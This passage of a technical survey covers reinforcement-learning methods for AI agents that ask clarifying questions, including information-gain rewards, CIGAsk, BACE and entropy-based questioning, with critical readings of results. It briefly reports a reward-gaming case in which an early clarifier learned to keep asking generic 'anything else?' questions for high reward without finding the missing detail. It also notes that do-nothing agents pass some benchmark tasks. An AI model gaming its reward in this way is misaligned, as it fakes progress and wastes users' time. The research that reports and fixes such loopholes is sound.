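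Deng and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the gift card number, but some of it may come from the second reply repeating that the old sneakers were black, synthetic and size 6, details that also appear in the goal text. The averaging also gives every token the same weight, so a long card number can count for more than the word "grey", even though a mistake about either would make the order wrong.

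If the clarifier doesn't ask a question, the conversation stays the same, so the two probabilities are equal and the reward is exactly 0. Silence therefore scores higher than a pointless confirmation like the one about the sneakers. But training compares each candidate's reward with the group's average, so a useful question from another candidate can make silence less likely. If six of the eight candidates are silent and the other two earn 0.65 and −0.05, the average is 0.075, and silence becomes slightly less likely. Training on this reward can thus teach the clarifier when to ask as well as what to ask. However, the reward doesn't account for the user's time, so a question worth 0.01 still scores higher than silence.

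In early experiments, the clarifier learned to keep asking whether the user had any additional information to provide, which earned high rewards without identifying what was missing. This worked because the usual τ-bench simulator reveals its instructions gradually and responds to almost any question by revealing more. Deng and colleagues then trained the clarifier with a stricter simulator that gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions and answers vague ones with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked". They kept the usual simulator for testing.

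The strict simulator closes this loophole but isn't necessarily more realistic. A real customer might answer "Is there anything else I should know?" with exactly the missing detail, but a clarifier trained with the strict simulator has learned not to ask that question.

A simulated user can also be too predictable. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), agents trained with a simulator whose replies varied little kept earning high rewards in training, but their performance on a separate benchmark fell. More varied replies prevented the decline.

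### Results on the customer-service tasks

The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent. The clarifier trained only on retail tasks, so the airline tasks test whether it can handle a new domain.

| Clarifier | Retail success (115 tasks) | Airline success (50 tasks) | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
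| Trained on a judge's scores | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the reply | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the user states everything at the start | 20% | 16% | 18% | 0 |

Training cut the number of questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and raised average success by 2.9 percentage points over the untrained clarifier. Compared with using no clarifier, the trained clarifier led to success on about two more retail tasks and one or two more airline tasks.

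Deng and colleagues also paired the trained clarifier with four other agents. They report that average success across all five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, although the agents' individual results average 27.0%. These averages give the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 retail tasks. With every task weighted equally, the gain is about 2.6 points, or roughly four tasks out of 165.

All five agents improved in both domains, but some gains amounted to one more completed task. The largest gain was 12 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 on airline tasks. An untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier raised that agent's airline success by 10 points, but it asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained clarifier.

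For comparison, Deng and colleagues had a language model score the candidate questions for quality and relevance without seeing the user's replies. The resulting clarifier did as well as theirs on retail tasks but worse than no clarifier on airline tasks (8.0% against 14.3%). This fits Zhang, Knox and Choi's finding that a question is better judged by the answer it leads to than on its own, though the airline difference is only about three tasks.

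The next row of the table is another reason for caution. In that version, the reward was the goal's log-probability after the reply, without subtracting the log-probability before the question. All eight candidates in a group follow the same conversation, so subtracting their shared starting log-probability shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't change how each compares with the group's average. The two versions should therefore have learned the same behaviour unless they scored silence differently. If they scored it the same way, the five-point gap between them is due to chance, and the judge's result could be too.

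Giving this agent complete information in the first message raised its average success only from 15.4% to 18% (last row of the table). The trained clarifier came close to 18%, and on airline tasks it did slightly better than the agent that was told everything at the start. Deng and colleagues suggest that agents cope better with details that arrive one at a time, but the airline difference is less than one task.

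Most of the agent's failures must therefore have other causes. In one case, the clarifier established the customer's budget for a cabin upgrade, but the agent had already booked the upgrade without the confirmation the airline's rules required. Li and colleagues found that only 10.9% of the uncertain steps in τ-bench needed information from the user, which supports this conclusion.

The airline tasks are also flawed because an agent can pass some of them by doing nothing. τ-bench mostly checks whether the records are correct at the end, so an inactive agent passes when the right response is to refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The 38% figure is far above Qwen3-8B's 17.3% on airline tasks,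 and also above the five agents' average of 29.9% with the trained clarifier. An intervention could therefore raise airline success just by making an agent act less.

Li and colleagues later included the clarifier as a comparison when they tested PROUR. The clarifier raised average success from 17.4% to 22.9%, a larger gain than Deng and colleagues had found with the same agent. But Ask-before-Plan, a 2024 method that doesn't use this reward, reached 23.6%.

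PROUR provides better evidence for the reward. It trains its question writer on the same formula, except that the correct next action replaces the user's goal when the agent checks records. Li and colleagues compared the trained writer with an untrained copy of the same small model, keeping everything else fixed. The success rate was 28.2% with training and 22.5% without. An untrained model almost 20 times as large reached 26.4%.

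### CIGAsk and its two training signals

CIGAsk applies the idea to a model that both asks and answers. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested it mainly on PACIFIC, the collection of questions about financial reports that Berant and colleagues also used. Deng, Lei and colleagues (*PACIFIC*, 2022) built the collection by having finance students turn existing questions into conversations and make some of them ambiguous by leaving out a detail, such as the year. The label "ambiguous" therefore reflects a deliberate edit, which makes it more reliable than an opinion about whether the question seems unclear. About 16% of the queries are ambiguous.

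The model can reason, ask up to three questions and then answer. GRPO trains it with a reward that has three parts:

- Answer quality. This is an F1 score from 0 to 1 for the words that the final answer shares with the correct one.
- Information gain. For each question, a program computes how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer. It limits the result to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3.
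- An ambiguity bonus. This depends on the human label and on whether the model asked:

| Query | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus alone favours asking even when a query is probably clear. If the chance that a query is ambiguous is $p$, asking earns $0.3p - 0.3(1-p)$ on average and not asking earns $-0.3p$, so asking is better whenever $p$ is above 1/3. With a bonus of +0.3 for correctly not asking, the cutoff would be 1/2.

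CIGAsk measures the gain from a question by comparing the conversation with and without the user's reply. It keeps the question in both versions, so it gives credit only for what the user adds. Deng, Li and colleagues remove the question as well as the reply, so their reward can also give credit for a lucky guess in the question's wording.

Deng and colleagues' clarifier scores its own questions, so the scores can shift as training changes the model. CIGAsk uses scores from a frozen copy of the model instead. When Li, Wu and Meng used the model being trained as the scorer, F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the share of ambiguous queries that prompted a question fell from 87% to 23%.

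Deng and colleagues' training was stable without a frozen scorer, but their clarifier only writes questions. CIGAsk's model also has to answer, so a change in how it answers directly affects the scores. Each CIGAsk result comes from a single training run.

GPT-4o plays the user, with instructions much like those of the strict simulator. It gives one detail at a time, asks for a more specific question if the model's is vague, and never mentions figures from the report. Replacing it with Qwen2.5-7B made little difference (F1 of 0.783), but Qwen2.5-3B lowered F1 to 0.677. A good question gets little reward if the reply is wrong. In a check of eight conversations, the 7B model's replies matched what the user meant in all eight, but the 3B model's did in only one. Asked which period the user meant, the 3B model replied "Fiscal Year 2019" when the user meant the change from the first quarter to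 the second.

### What each signal teaches

Before GRPO, Li, Wu and Meng fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions. The fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.581 on PACIFIC but asked no clarifying questions. It must have asked some occasionally in the varied responses it produced during GRPO training, or GRPO would have had no questions to reinforce.

Training on example questions doesn't always fail like this. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out which object a user meant. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to ask the right number of questions in most cases, and GRPO did not improve on that.

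The next table shows what happened when Li, Wu and Meng removed parts of the reward. The last column is calculated from the two asking rates, assuming that 16% of queries are ambiguous.

| Reward | F1, all queries | F1 after a question | Asks on ambiguous queries | Asks on clear queries | Share of questions on clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61% |
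| No ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% | 53% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% | 53% |
| Answer quality only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68% |

The bonus had the largest effect on how well the model learned when to ask. Without it, the model asked on only 17% of the ambiguous queries, even though it still received credit for informative questions. It also wasted more of its questions, sometimes by writing the user's reply itself or merely restating the query.

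The information gain reward mainly improved the content of the model's questions. In one example, a user asks for the operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that was only prompted asked for "more context", got no new information and gave a wrong total. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and found the right figure. With a smaller 3B model, removing the information gain reward left the number of questions about the same, but the F1 of answers given after a question fell almost to zero.

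This division of labour is partly built into CIGAsk, which rescales the information gains within each group of responses to average zero. Even a helpful question therefore becomes less likely if its gain is below average. The signal can rank questions but can't directly make the model ask more often. Deng and colleagues' method compares asking a question with not asking, so the same reward affects both whether the model asks and what it asks.

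Rewarding information gain still raised the asking rates indirectly, by 11 percentage points on ambiguous queries and 9 on clear ones. Better questions probably led to better answers, which increased the reward for asking.

Much of CIGAsk's improvement has little to do with asking clarifying questions. Training on answer quality alone raised F1 from 0.581 to 0.683, nearly half of the total rise to 0.795, while the model asked questions on fewer than 5% of all queries.

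The smaller differences in F1 may also be due to chance. With a bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.3, F1 was 0.702, lower than with no bonus, and with a bonus of 0.5 it was 0.703. This uneven pattern suggests that results vary by several points between runs. The bonus also raised the share of ambiguous queries on which the model asked a question from 17% to 87%, an increase too large to be explained by that variation.

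*Clarify or Answer* (2026) divides the work similarly for questions about images. One component learns from labels whether to ask or answer, and another learns through GRPO to write the clarifying question. Part of the reward goes to questions whose reply changes the final answer, whether or not the new answer is correct.

### How often CIGAsk asks unnecessarily

A model that asks clarifying questions on 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones will direct roughly 61% of its questions to users whose query was already clear, because clear queries are far more common. Out of 1,000 queries, 160 are ambiguous and prompt about 140 questions, while the other 840 are clear and prompt about 218. If only 5% of queries were ambiguous, about 85% of the questions would follow clear queries.

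CIGAsk's reward includes a penalty of 0.3 for asking a question when the query is clear, but the F1 score doesn't penalize these questions. Some may even raise the score, because the simulated user knows what the query means and can confirm an interpretation that the model doubted.

The method doesn't always cause over-asking. When Li, Wu and Meng trained Gemma 2 9B the same way, it asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones, and about 17% of its questions were unnecessary. Its F1 was 0.774, nearly as high as the main model's. With one run per model, it is hard to tell whether Gemma is better suited to the training or the result was due to chance.

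Li, Wu and Meng also compare this Gemma model with one that Berant and colleagues trained to adjust to the penalty for asking a question, which they list with an F1 of 0.726. However, half of the queries in Berant and colleagues' test were ambiguous, compared with 16% in Li, Wu and Meng's. Berant and colleagues' model scored 0.657 on ambiguous queries and 0.795 on clear ones, so with 16% ambiguous queries its average would be about 0.773. CIGAsk's lead in F1 then disappears, although Berant and colleagues' model asked questions on only 43% of the ambiguous queries and 21% of the clear ones. Those rates are averages over several penalties, including one high enough to make most questions not worth asking.

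On general-knowledge questions from two other collections, the main CIGAsk model asked clarifying questions much less often, on 5.6% and 9.4% of queries. Some were sensible, such as asking which year a user meant when they wanted to know who had won the Oscar for best director "this month". But when given a trivia question about a gangster's release from Alcatraz, the model repeated it almost word for word and asked whether that was what the user meant.

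Li, Wu and Meng also retrained the model on AmbigQA's questions, where its answers exactly matched a correct one 51.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% after fine-tuning alone. Resolving ambiguity is unlikely to explain all of this gain, because the main model scored an F1 of only 25.9 out of 100 when answering from memory on one of the general-knowledge collections, which consists of similar search questions. The simulated user may have hinted at the answers, as in Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiments, or the scoring may have accepted any of several answers.

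### What the model's uncertainty contributes

Both systems use a model's uncertainty, but neither could learn from it alone. Deng, Li and colleagues' reward needs the user's true goal, which τ-bench supplies but a real user usually wouldn't. They name this as a limitation. CIGAsk needs the correct answer and a human label for every training query. Both systems use the model's probabilities to turn this information into a score for each question, but the goals, answers and labels that people wrote determine what the model learns to aim for.

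This differs from the drawing agent's entropy threshold, which needs no correct answer to trigger a question. Once trained, the clarifier and CIGAsk, unlike the drawing agent, don't calculate the probability of any goal or compare an entropy with a threshold. They decide whether to ask based on the conversation, so any estimate of uncertainty is implicit in that decision.

Kong and colleagues tried to reward questions without using the true goal. In InfoPO, a question earns a reward if the user's reply makes the agent's next action more probable than if the reply were replaced by "No information found". A reply can raise this probability by misleading the agent, so they combine this information-gain reward with a reward for completing the task. The information-gain reward counts for more when all attempts at a task have similar outcomes and for less when the outcomes differ.

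Most of the improvement from training depended on the task reward. Without it, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.455 to 0.312, compared with 0.267 for the untrained model. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.481 to 0.319, slightly below its untrained score of 0.326. With the full reward, generic questions were not a major problem. Of the turns with the highest information gain, 58.8% asked about specific missing details and 12.4% were generic questions.

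Li, Wu and Meng suggest replacing CIGAsk's human labels with an estimate of ambiguity based on the entropy of sampled answers. This may not work well, because training on entropy labels alone left CLAIM's model no better than chance on CLAMBER. In CIGAsk, the labels mattered most for deciding when to ask, and entropy has been least reliable for that decision. Correct answers may be easier to obtain than ambiguity labels, since a completed order or booking often records what the customer wanted, though not whether the original request was clear.

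## Asking about attributes until one candidate is left

Rewarding a question by what its answer reveals requires knowing the user's true goal or the correct answer. A system can choose informative questions without either if it has a list of everything the user might mean, such as the songs in a database. Each reply rules out some candidates, and the system measures its uncertainty by counting those that remain. The entropy is over the candidates themselves, whereas the drawing agent computed it over the sizes it predicted for a picture. If $b$ equally likely candidates remain, the entropy is $\log_2 b$ bits.

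### Choosing the attribute that splits the candidates most

*A Probabilistic Framework for Representing Dialog Systems and Entropy-Based Dialog Management* (Wu, Li and Lee, 2015) describes a spoken system that finds a song by asking about its attributes. The database holds 38,117 songs with 12 attributes, including album, singer, lyricist, language and emotion. At each turn, the system asks about the attribute whose values have the highest entropy among the remaining songs.

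This is also the question with the highest information gain. Let $G$ be the song the user wants and $A$ the value of one attribute. The song determines the attribute, so $H(G) = H(A) + H(G \mid A)$, and the expected drop in entropy from asking about the attribute is

$$H(G) - H(G \mid A) = H(A).$$

The system therefore only has to look at how the attribute values are spread over the remaining songs, without simulating any replies.

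Suppose six equally likely songs remain, with an entropy of $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits:

| Song | Lyricist | Singer | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ng | Ana | sad |
| 2 | Ortiz | Ana | happy |
| 3 | Park | Ana | calm |
| 4 | Ng | Ben | sad |
| 5 | Ortiz | Cal | sad |
| 6 | Quinn | Dee | sad |
| **Entropy of the attribute** | **1.92 bits** | **1.79 bits** | **1.25 bits** |

The system asks for the lyricist. "Park" or "Quinn" would identify the song, while "Ng" or "Ortiz" would leave two candidates. On average, 0.67 bits of uncertainty would remain after the answer.

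In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the user wants a song called "Under the Moonlight". The system asks for the album, and the answer leaves nine songs. It then asks for the lyricist, and that answer leaves three. Finally, it asks about the emotion, and the answer "a little bit sad" leaves one.

Wu and colleagues found that, with a simulated user who always answered correctly, the system needed an average of 3.3 questions per song, compared with 8.3 when questions were asked in random order. Part of this difference came from songs that no question could separate, because they had the same values for every attribute or had values missing. In these cases, the entropy rule stopped once every attribute had an entropy of zero, but the random strategy continued through all 12 attributes.

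A simpler rule, asking about the attribute with the most distinct values, did almost as well. The two rules can select different attributes when one value dominates. If 16 of 20 songs share a composer and the other four each have a different one, there are five composers but only 1.12 bits of entropy. An even split among three emotions has 1.58 bits, so the entropy rule would select emotion and the simpler rule would select composer. When the simulated users chose songs according to real listening habits, the entropy rule needed 3.07 questions and the simpler rule 3.22.

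Six people also tried the system by voice, with 60 conversations for each strategy. The entropy rule found the right song in 86.7% of them, after 5.2 turns on average, and random questions found it in 61.7%, after 6.2 turns. This comparison favours the entropy rule, because that version kept the speech recogniser's five best guesses at each reply and the random version kept only one. The rule based on distinct values also kept five guesses, and it succeeded in 48 conversations (80%), four fewer than the entropy rule.

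### When the most informative question is not the best one

The entropy rule scores only the next question, so it can lead to more questions overall. In the six-song table, asking for the lyricist first means that songs 1, 2, 4 and 5 need a second question, for an average of 1.67 questions. Asking for the singer first removes less entropy, but it identifies songs 4, 5 and 6 immediately. The other three songs are all sung by Ana, and a question about emotion separates them, so the average is 1.5.

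Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, compute the best possible strategy by working backwards from small sets of candidates. If $C$ is the current set and $C_v$ contains the candidates that would remain after the reply $v$, the lowest possible average number of further questions is

$$V(C) = \min_a \Big(1 + \sum_{v} \frac{|C_v|}{|C|}\,V(C_v)\Big),$$

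where $a$ ranges over the attributes that split the set, and $V(C) = 0$ if one candidate is left or no attribute can split the set. For the six songs this gives 1.5. The method becomes impractical for long lists because the number of sets that could arise grows too quickly.

Dutta and colleagues compared seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, against this strategy. The models had to identify a hidden item in a table of 25 to 300 items by asking about one attribute at a time, without tools. All of them narrowed the list steadily but asked more questions than necessary.

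An attribute can also split the candidates well but make no difference to the result. In another experiment by Dutta and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote product descriptions for simulated users who had hidden preferences about tone, length and format. Each preference had two equally likely values, and therefore an entropy of 1 bit, but the program that checked the descriptions ignored tone. A strategy that gave tone a low weight and asked at most two questions passed 37.5% of the checks, while a strategy that never asked passed 4.2%.

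Users may not know the answer to a question about an attribute. Wu and colleagues assumed that users know every attribute of the song they want, but few people can name a song's lyricist. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a system for household robots that is meant to account for this. If somebody says "bring me a book" and several are in view, the system finds the attributes with the highest information gain. It breaks ties with a ranking from 1,200 people, who looked at a picture of an object, closed it and ordered the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text and colour usually came near the top, and size came last for every type of object.

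People answered one question about each scene, and a model then tried to identify the object. It was right 88.5% of the time with this system's questions, 79.4% when Gemini 3 Pro asked questions with no restrictions, and 73.7% when Gemini chose a single attribute to ask about. People also found the system's questions easiest to answer. However, Terashima and colleagues didn't test information gain without the ranking, so the results don't show that the ranking helped. Some of the advantage may come from wording. For one shelf, both the system and Gemini asked about colour, but only the system's question listed the choices: "the red, orange or white one?"

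### Stopping at an entropy threshold

A system that can't be sure of the replies needs another way to decide when it has asked enough. White, Poesia and colleagues (2021), in *Open-domain clarification question generation without question examples*, used an entropy threshold for this. Their agent plays a version of Twenty Questions, in which a person has one of several photographs in mind and the agent asks yes/no questions to find it. It works as follows:

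1. A model that captions images describes each photograph. A program turns the noun phrases into questions, so "a man riding a motorcycle in a parking lot" produces "Is there a motorcycle?".
2. Another model predicts the reply to each question for each photograph.
3. The agent asks the question with the highest information gain over the photographs.
4. It uses the reply to update the probability of each photograph. No photograph drops out entirely, because the predicted replies may be wrong.
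5. It guesses when the entropy falls below 1.0 or after 20 questions.

The method needs only captioned images, not example questions. But real photographs are hard to split evenly. With ten random images, the first question lowered the entropy from 3.32 to 2.80 bits on average, while a perfect split would have lowered it to 2.32. When five of the images showed one subject and five another, such as motorcycles and baseball, the first question lowered it to 2.60 on average.

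White and colleagues had 40 people play ten games each, in one of two versions:

| Game | Correct before any questions | Correct afterwards | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images, no description | 10.0% | 75.5% | 6.4 |
| 25 images, person describes the image first | 58.5% | 75.0% | 7.2 |

The second version is closer to ordinary clarification because the person has already made a request. Questions added 16.5 percentage points in this version, compared with 65.5 in the first, although the agent asked slightly more of them.

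Raising the threshold leads to fewer questions and lower accuracy. The threshold of 1.0 appears to be in bits, since the paper's other entropies are. That makes it fairly loose, because two equally likely images have an entropy of exactly 1 bit. If the agent has narrowed the choice to two images and gives one a probability of 0.51, it will stop and guess.

### A shopping game with a price for each question

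The threshold doesn't specify how much a question should improve accuracy. Khebour and Krishnaswamy make this explicit in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (November 2026) by scoring an agent on both its answers and its questions.

Their game uses conversations from a collection of virtual shopping scenes. For the first version of the collection, described in *SIMMC 2.0*, Kottur, Moon and colleagues (2021) had a simulator generate 11,000 dialogues and people rephrase them. The scenes contain many similar items, so "that one" in a question like "How highly rated is that one?" could often refer to any of several items.

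The agent receives the conversation and a numbered list of the objects the shopper could mean. It can name one, which ends the game, or ask about one of eleven attributes:

- the object's brand, price, customer rating, size or available sizes
- whether it is in the left or right half of the scene, or in the top or bottom half
- whether another remaining candidate is to its left, to its right, above it or below it

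The list includes each object's position but not its colour or type, because the game is text-only. A program plays the shopper and always gives the true value. The agent earns 1 point for the right object, loses 1 for a wrong one and pays 0.1 for each question, up to three. Its average reward is therefore

$$\bar r = (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1) - 0.1 \times \text{questions per game}.$$

The test set has 2,483 games. In 1,701 of them, the request is clear and the list contains only one object. The other 782 requests are ambiguous.

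Khebour and Krishnaswamy count the questions each game needs using an oracle, a program that knows the right object and therefore the reply to every question. The oracle keeps asking about the attribute that best splits the remaining candidates until one is left. By this count, 550 test games need one question, 184 need two and 48 need three or more, including 12 that no set of questions can resolve. Khebour and Krishnaswamy call these numbers optimal, but the oracle chooses one question at a time, so it can miss a shorter sequence of questions, as the entropy rule does with the six songs.

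### Imitating the oracle

The oracle computes a best or nearly best policy that a model can learn by imitation. Khebour and Krishnaswamy recorded the oracle's action at each turn of each training game and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to imitate it. The model does not have the oracle's access to the identity of the right object. It learns which attribute to ask about for a given list of candidates, and to answer once the replies leave only one.

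Only 162 of the 11,082 training games needed exactly three questions. To provide more practice, the researchers created 18,600 additional games, each requiring one to three questions, by removing some candidates from real ambiguous games and sometimes changing which object was correct.

The extra games helped with later questions, but the model didn't need them to learn when to ask the first one. After training on 150 games, it already asked questions for nearly all the ambiguous requests and few of the clear ones (F1 of 0.973), but its reward was only 0.688. Training on all the real games raised the reward to 0.908, and adding the altered ones raised it to 0.938. On a sample of games that needed at least two questions, accuracy rose from 33% to 71% and then to 88%.

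Imitation training counts an unnecessary question and a wrong answer equally, as departures from the oracle, so the model would behave the same way if questions were five times as burdensome. This weakness doesn't show up in this game.

### Training only the choice between asking and answering

Reinforcement learning can take the price into account because it learns from the reward. But if one model both decides and writes, correcting a bad decision to ask also changes the parameters that write the questions. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's method, BACE (Belief-Aware Critic with Epistemic tracking), avoids this by freezing the model that imitates the oracle and training a separate chooser. Each turn goes as follows:

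1. A program works out which candidates fit all the replies so far and adds this list to the prompt.
2. The frozen model reads the prompt and writes one possible question and one possible answer.
3. The chooser estimates the reward that would follow from asking and from answering. It is a small trainable addition to the same language model. Besides the text, it receives numbers such as how many candidates are left, how many questions the agent has used and how much entropy the proposed question should leave.
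4. The agent takes the action with the higher estimate.

The chooser first learns from 150 games in which the researchers play out both options at every turn, so it can compare them directly. It then plays another 11,040 games and learns from the rewards.

The two comparison methods, GRPO and ArCHer, start from the same imitation model as BACE but continue to train the writing. GRPO scores each conversation as a whole, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get the same credit. ArCHer estimates the value of each turn separately.

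### Results

The table shows results on the test games. The last two columns give the share of games in which the agent asked as many questions as the oracle and then named the right object. The results for GRPO, ArCHer and BACE are averages of five training runs.

| Method | Reward | Accuracy | Questions per game | Two-question games | Games needing three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to answer at once | 0.584 | 79.2% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
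| Untrained, no instructions about asking | 0.486 | 78.2% | 0.79 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Imitating the oracle | 0.938 | 99.0% | 0.43 | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 98.3% | 0.39 | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 97.9% | 0.40 | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 99.2% | 0.43 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Without instructions about asking, the untrained model asked on 51.9% of the clear requests and failed to ask on 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It would have scored higher by never asking. However, most of the replies scored as questions did not try to clarify anything. In a smaller development set of 960 games, 368 of the model's first replies counted as questions. Of these, 234 were offers, such as to add an item to the shopper's cart, and only six asked which object the shopper meant. So the model's problem was hardly ever asking for clarification, rather than asking at the wrong times.

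Using the untrained model's own confidence to decide when to ask helped only a little. In one version, the model asked a question when it gave no candidate a probability of at least 0.6. It never asked on clear requests, but it also failed to ask on 40% of the ambiguous ones. Its reward was 0.646, compared with 0.684 for asking exactly one question in every game. The model skipped these questions because it was too confident in one candidate. If it had treated the listed candidates as equally likely, none would have had a probability above 0.5 in an ambiguous game, and it would have asked every time.

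BACE's lead over imitation, 0.002, is too small to matter. A player that always named the right object and asked as many questions as the oracle would earn about 0.957, so neither method had much room to improve. In the games needing three or more questions, BACE's advantage is about four games out of 48. BACE also depends on imitation for its questions, so it still needs the oracle. But it can make up for weaker training. When its frozen writer had learned only from the real games, 2,000 games of reinforcement learning raised the reward from 0.908 to 0.945, the highest figure in the paper.

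GRPO and ArCHer did worse mainly because they stopped asking one question too soon. In one game, a shopper asks about a grey jacket, and the list has eight candidates, five of them the same model of jacket. Asking about the brand leaves five, and asking which side of the scene the jacket is on leaves two. The imitation model and BACE then asked whether the jacket was at the top or bottom and chose correctly, while GRPO and ArCHer guessed between the two and chose the wrong one.

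GRPO's average also includes a poor run, in which one of the five models mostly stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training games and ended with a reward of 0.881. The published figures for the development games imply that one GRPO model never asked a question in them, although the paper reports that every run kept asking questions in the test games. GRPO may therefore be less reliable than its test score suggests.

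### Why the price leads to one rule

In every run, more than 99% of BACE's decisions followed one rule: ask while more than one candidate is left. A short calculation shows why. If $b$ candidates are equally likely, a guess is right with probability $1/b$ and earns on average

$$\frac{1}{b} - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{b}\Big) = \frac{2}{b} - 1.$$

A question that identifies the right object, followed by the correct answer, earns $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the price of the question. Asking is better when

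$$\lambda < 2 - \frac{2}{b}.$$

| Candidates left | Average reward for guessing | Reward after one decisive question | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 10 | −0.80 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Even with two candidates left, a question that settles which is right would raise the expected score by ten times the penalty for asking it. A model that uses all three questions and picks the right object still scores 0.7, compared with an average of 0 for guessing between two.

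The chooser thus learned a rule that a programmer could have written in one line. Several versions of BACE that followed the rule earned exactly the same reward on the development games, because the frozen writer gave them the same questions and answers, so a hand-written rule would have done as well. Learning the rule was also unreliable in shorter runs. One chooser asked on 95% of ambiguous turns after two rounds of training, on none after three and on 84% after five.

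The rule has exceptions, even with this penalty per question. Suppose a question can only divide the $b$ candidates into $m$ groups, and the agent guesses after the answer. Its chance of being right rises from $1/b$ to $m/b$, so the question adds $2(m-1)/b$ to the average reward. A yes/no question adds $2/b$, which is less than the 0.1 penalty once there are more than 20 candidates. It may still be worth asking then, but only if better questions follow.

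BACE ran into this problem in a game with 39 candidates. It asked whether the object was on the left or right, which left 20, and whether it was at the top or bottom, which left ten. Then it repeated the first question, which ruled out no candidates, and guessed wrong. A guess among ten after three questions scores −1.1 on average, worse than the −0.95 for guessing among all 39 at the start. The imitation model asked about the customer rating, which left two candidates, and the available sizes, which left one. BACE was right to keep asking, but the frozen model that wrote its questions had proposed poor ones.

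The rule also assumes that the candidates are equally likely. If one has a probability $p$ of being right, naming it earns $2p - 1$ on average, so a question with a penalty of 0.1 is worthwhile only when $p$ is below 0.95. A shop assistant who is 97% sure which jacket a customer means should answer without asking, even though other jackets are possible.

Under Khebour and Krishnaswamy's scoring, the questions in White and colleagues' ten-image game would have added about 1.31 to the reward, with a penalty of 0.64 for asking them. In the game that began with a description, they would have added 0.33 with a penalty of 0.72, so guessing immediately would have been better on average.

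### Lists, clear requests and perfect replies

Deciding whether to ask is unusually easy in the shopping game because the agent is given a list of the objects the user might mean. The agent only has to check whether the list has more than one object, which explains why 150 training games were almost enough. A real assistant would first have to work out which objects belong on the list. According to *What are you referring to?* (2023), the original shopping scenes contain 27.6 objects on average and up to 141.

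A language model can propose the candidates itself. In *BED-LLM* (2025), the model writes a set of candidates and then questions that divide them into roughly equal groups. This worked well when the candidates were distinct, but less well when they were complex and overlapped. Because the model writes the candidates, it may also leave out the right one and stop with a wrong one left.

The object the shopper wants in the game is also often arbitrary. The later conversation settles on one object for only 49% of the ambiguous test requests. For the others, the researchers took the first of two remaining objects or picked a candidate at random. The games are still fair because the replies always fit the chosen object, but these arbitrary choices remove any clue about which object a shopper would be more likely to want.

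Correct replies matter most because strict elimination permanently removes the right candidate after a wrong reply. The agent may then be left with a single wrong candidate and no apparent uncertainty. Wu and colleagues' voice system and White and colleagues' agent adjust probabilities instead, which lets them recover from a wrong reply. But the number of candidates may then never fall to one, so the designers have to choose a probability threshold for stopping. Wu and colleagues stopped once a song's probability passed 80%.

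The agent in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) shows the risk in a setting where mistakes are serious. It uses a database that links diagnoses to symptoms. Given a patient's first symptoms, it retrieves up to eight possible diagnoses and treats them as equally likely. It then asks about the symptom with the highest information gain, removes the diagnoses that don't fit the reply and repeats. The rule is to stop when a diagnosis has a probability above 0.95, which, with equal starting probabilities and strict elimination, happens only when one diagnosis is left. The agent also stops after five questions or when no question would help.

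The agent then passes its findings to a chatbot. On 1,034 synthetic cases, five chatbots named the exact diagnosis first in 58% to 71% of cases with the agent, and in at most 11% without it. Some of this gap arises because the test required exact names, which the agent's database could supply. Always answering "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%, more than any chatbot without the agent. When a diagnosis only had to be in the right standard medical grouping, the chatbots scored 79% to 81% with the agent and 27% to 46% without it. The test compares asking with not asking, so it doesn't show whether choosing symptoms by entropy is better than another method.

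The simulated patients always answered correctly. If real patients got one answer in 20 wrong, about 23% would give at least one wrong answer in five questions, which could rule out the right diagnosis. Abbasian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adjusting the probabilities of diagnoses instead of ruling them out. Even an accurate answer can mislead the agent, because a "no" removes every diagnosis linked to that symptom, and people with an illness often don't have all of its symptoms.

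## When a question helps during a long agent task

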